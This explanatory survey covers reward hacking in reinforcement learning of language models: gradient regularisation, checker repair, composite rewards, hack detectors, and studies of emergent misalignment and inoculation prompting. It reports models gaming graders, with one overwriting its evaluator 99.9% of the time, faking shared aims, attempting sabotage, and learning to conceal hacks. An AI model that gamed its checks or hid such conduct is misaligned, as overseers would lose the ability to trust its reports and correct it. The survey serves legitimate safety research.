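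To make this precise, suppose that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between responses. Take pairs of responses that are at most δ apart but whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is greater than Lδ. If such pairs make up a share P of all pairs that the policy produces, the proxy's average Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2·(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))²·P,

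where σ is the sigmoid function. In each such pair, a rater would prefer the first response with a probability between 1 − σ(Lδ) and σ(Lδ), whereas the proxy predicts a probability above σ(K) or below 1 − σ(K). The excess loss is the KL divergence between the two predictions, which is never less than twice their squared difference. If the true rewards differ by at most 0.1, the proxy rewards differ by more than 2 and a tenth of all pairs are like this, the excess is at least 0.025 nats.

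The other half of the argument connects these pairs to the policy's weights. At a flat maximum, a small change in the weights barely lowers the expected proxy reward. Changing the weights shifts the responses, so a small shift in the responses must also barely lower it. If the proxy's slope changes only gradually from one response to the next, the slope around the policy's typical response must be small, and steep pairs can occur only among untypical responses. However, the published proposition gives only an upper bound on the size of this shift, and a guarantee also needs a lower bound. The proof also assumes continuous actions, so for language models the support comes mainly from the experiments.

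### The algorithm

The method maximises the expected proxy reward minus a penalty of γ times the squared length of the gradient. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, sharp or flat, but training with random samples never stays exactly there. At 0.1 units from the top, peaks with curvatures of 1 and 10 have gradients of 0.1 and 1, so the penalty on the sharper peak is a hundred times as large.

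Differentiating this penalty exactly would be expensive, so the algorithm estimates it in three steps:

1. Sample and score a batch of responses, and compute the gradient g₁ of the training loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights temporarily by ε·g₁, a tiny step that makes the loss worse, and compute the gradient g₂ there on the same responses.
3. Restore the weights and update them with g₁ + γ·(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

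The last term measures how quickly the gradient changes along its own direction. ε was 0.001 in all the main experiments. γ was also 0.001 in the mathematics experiments, so the update reduced to g₂, the gradient at the slightly worse weights.

The second gradient adds little time because generating the responses takes far longer than updating the policy. In one set-up, generation took 7.4 seconds, while the second gradient lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Strictly, the shifted policy should generate its own responses for the second step. In a small test, however, reusing the old responses avoided generating more and gave a higher best result (58.4% against 53.0%).

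### Results with a reward model

The first test used reward models and general instructions. The table shows win rates against reference responses. It adds gradient regularisation to the earlier comparison of resets with a fixed KL penalty, and gives all three repetitions for the middle model size.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion, run 1 | 1.5 billion, run 2 | 1.5 billion, run 3 | 3 billion |
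|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation came first in every column except run 3, which had the most accurate reward model and where resets led by 2.2 points. Ackermann and colleagues suggest there was less hacking to prevent in that run. Gradient regularisation, their own method, beat resets most clearly when the reward model was weaker.

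GPT-4.1-Nano both labelled the comparisons used to train the reward models and judged the final responses. The results therefore show that the policy produced responses GPT-4.1-Nano favoured, not that they met an independent standard.

The summarisation experiments did have a separate gold model, but their results are less favourable to gradient regularisation. The main comparison on that task leaves it out. In the small test of reusing responses, which used the same task and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the best win rate with gradient regularisation was 58.4%. In the results reported earlier, the same model reached 62.2% with a fixed KL penalty and 78.1% with resets. The small test had one run per setting and may have trained for less time, so the figures may not be comparable, but they do not support the claim that explicit regularisation improves on resets in general.

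### Results with rules and with a model as judge

The mathematics experiments used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In one version a rule checked the answer, and in the other a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on new problems.

| Method | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
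|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty did not help when the rule computed the reward, which supports the engineers who dropped it. But the larger model lost nearly all its initial ability when it was trained with the judge and without any restraint. The smaller model learned to exploit the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and invented tags. The case for training without a penalty evidently does not extend to all machine-computed rewards.

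The comparison is somewhat unfair to the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues took its coefficient from their earlier experiments without tuning it for mathematics. They did the same for γ, but tried two learning rates for their own method.

Part of the gain from gradient regularisation with the rule came from a lopsided reward. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, while formatting checks offered up to 3. Without regularisation, the small policy perfected its formatting but answered less accurately. Gradient regularisation shifted the balance back towards accuracy, but an engineer could also try simply giving formatting less weight.

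On MATH, a harder set of problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46.3% to 54.8% with unrestrained training and to 57.6% with gradient regularisation. Between steps 250 and 1,000, the unrestrained policy improved only on the easiest fifth of problems and got worse on the rest. The researchers interpret this as hacking of a rule-based reward, but it could also be explained by ordinary overfitting or by the formatting reward, which was given for words such as "First" and "Next".

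An increase in the length of the gradient can also be a warning sign of hacking. The length increased as hacking began in the unrestrained run with the judge, and an engineer can measure it without knowing the true reward. The signal would be misleading if the proxy were both flat and wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then encourage hacking, though they did not observe this.

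### Stronger tests

All of these restraints leave the flaw in the checker. Repairing the flaw removes the incentive to exploit it, as the renaming checker did for the train puzzles. That repair worked because the researchers knew that the trains' names should make no difference to a genuine solution. Hidden tests with new inputs apply the same idea to code, since a program that returns memorised outputs fails them. If the policy writes its own tests, engineers need either other tests that it cannot access or a method such as MONA.

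Engineers can look for loopholes in a checker before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many deliberately faulty responses to see which it accepts. This can reveal, for example, that the checker runs only the tests the policy can see, or accepts printed text as evidence that the code works.

Repairing tests and graders can take little effort. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Fixing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the problem. In another study, stricter graders for AI agents cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks the agents completed honestly. But language models do not write such repairs reliably. In one case, 61.9% of the tests they wrote were defective and rejected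 the correct solution.

Language-model judges are harder to fix. Researchers fine-tuned one kind of judge on the symbols that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses they had seen in training. A new search then found other symbols that fooled the fine-tuned judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Making a checker more accurate on ordinary responses improves the trained policy less than one might expect. One checker recognised equivalent answers far more accurately than a standard one, but training with it raised the policy's score by only 0.8 points. The errors it corrected were mostly rejections of correct answers, which slow learning but don't reward wrong answers.

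*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of training gives no advantage in detecting incorrect responses that the verifier accepted. Correct responses and successful hacks both appear in the record with a reward of 1, so someone has to inspect the responses themselves. The paper proposes auditing some of them and using the results to correct the updates. If 1% of accepted responses are hacks, a random sample of 300 will include at least one hack about 95% of the time.

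Occasional use of a perfect checker may not be enough. In the experiments with trigger words, using one at every tenth step replaced permanent stagnation with a delay, but preventing collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger.

### Composite rewards

Another remedy is to add a second signal that covers what the checker misses. Suppose a user asks for a summary that contains the word "harbour" three times. A program can check this by counting the word, so a policy may learn to write "harbour harbour harbour" and little else. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work that adds either a preference reward model or a language model that judges whether the response does what the user meant. Either addition needs extra memory and computation throughout training.

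The added signal is itself a proxy. If it is a learned reward model, it brings back the over-optimisation that verifiable rewards were supposed to avoid, and with it the original reason for a KL penalty. Simply adding the preference score to the checker's reward would also let a high preference score make up for a wrong answer. Engineers can avoid this by using the preference score only to rank responses that have passed the checker.

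A related design uses the weaker signal only when the stronger one provides nothing to learn from. When every response in a group fails the checker, the group gives GRPO no training signal because all the rewards are equal. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model that grades individual reasoning steps supplied rewards only for these groups. This avoided the hacking that occurred when the same model supplied the whole reward.

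### Penalties for detected hacks

Engineers can also try to detect hacks and reduce their reward. Suppose a hack always passes the tests, a detector catches it with probability d, and a caught hack earns −1 instead of 1. The average reward for hacking is then 1 − 2d. With d = 0.2, this is 0.6, so hacking still earns more than trying to solve the problem whenever the policy's success rate on that problem is below 60%. With d = 0.5, the average reward for hacking is 0.

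Detectors of reward hacking by coding agents are not yet dependable. One language model scored 0.63, on a scale where 1 means no missed hacks and no false alarms, even when it could compare ten attempts side by side. On hacks that depend on the meaning of the code, it scored between 0 and 0.4.

Signals from inside the policy may work better. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues that the survey describes, a small model called Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated it, and eventually did so 99.9% of the time. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked such shortcuts, then reduced the advantage of responses that scored high on it, so that training reinforced them less. Hacking fell to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing this activity only while the model wrote its responses was much less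 effective, leaving hacking at 72.3%. The experiment covered one kind of exploit.

Penalties for detected hacks can also teach a policy to conceal its hacking instead of giving it up.

### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

A policy that learns to cheat on tests may also change in ways unrelated to tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to hack rewards, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to hack, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, to pretend to share its developers' aims, and to attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent.

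Ordinary safety training with human feedback on chat prompts was not enough. The model then behaved well in conversations that resembled those prompts, but it remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which it acts over many steps. Three other measures worked:

- preventing the model from hacking in the first place
- using more varied situations in safety training
- telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, which researchers call inoculation prompting.

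With inoculation prompting, the model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers made hacking much easier to learn than normal by supplying the strategies and choosing environments known to be vulnerable. The study shows that hacking can lead to misaligned behaviour elsewhere, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

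### How inoculation prompting works

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) examined the method in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses. Engineers use the training prompts to instruct the model to show the unwanted trait, then remove that instruction when they use the model.

In the simplest experiment, every example answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts also said "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but answered in English once the instruction was removed. When the prompts instead included an instruction about capitals, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

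The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model as a whole less. A simple calculation makes this plausible. When training makes an example response more likely, the push on that response's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the response's current probability. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 0.001 to 0.9, 1 − p falls from 0.999 to 0.1, and the push shrinks about tenfold.

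An instruction's effect depends on its meaning. For models trained on insecure code, both a general instruction to be malicious and a specific one about subtle errors in code reduced the broader misalignment. A similar instruction about writing code, with no reference to errors, did not reduce it.

Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on examples of reward hacking, which made it misaligned in unrelated conversations. Inoculating the model with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning greatly reduced this misalignment, but the model still learned to hack rewards and did so when the instruction was removed.

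The method also doesn't fully prevent the broader misalignment. Models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt could give misaligned answers when a later prompt contained "You write insecure code", although that sentence had not appeared in training. The researchers could not explain this. A user who mentions hacking for an innocent reason might also trigger misaligned answers, so engineers who can repair the tests have good reason to do that first.
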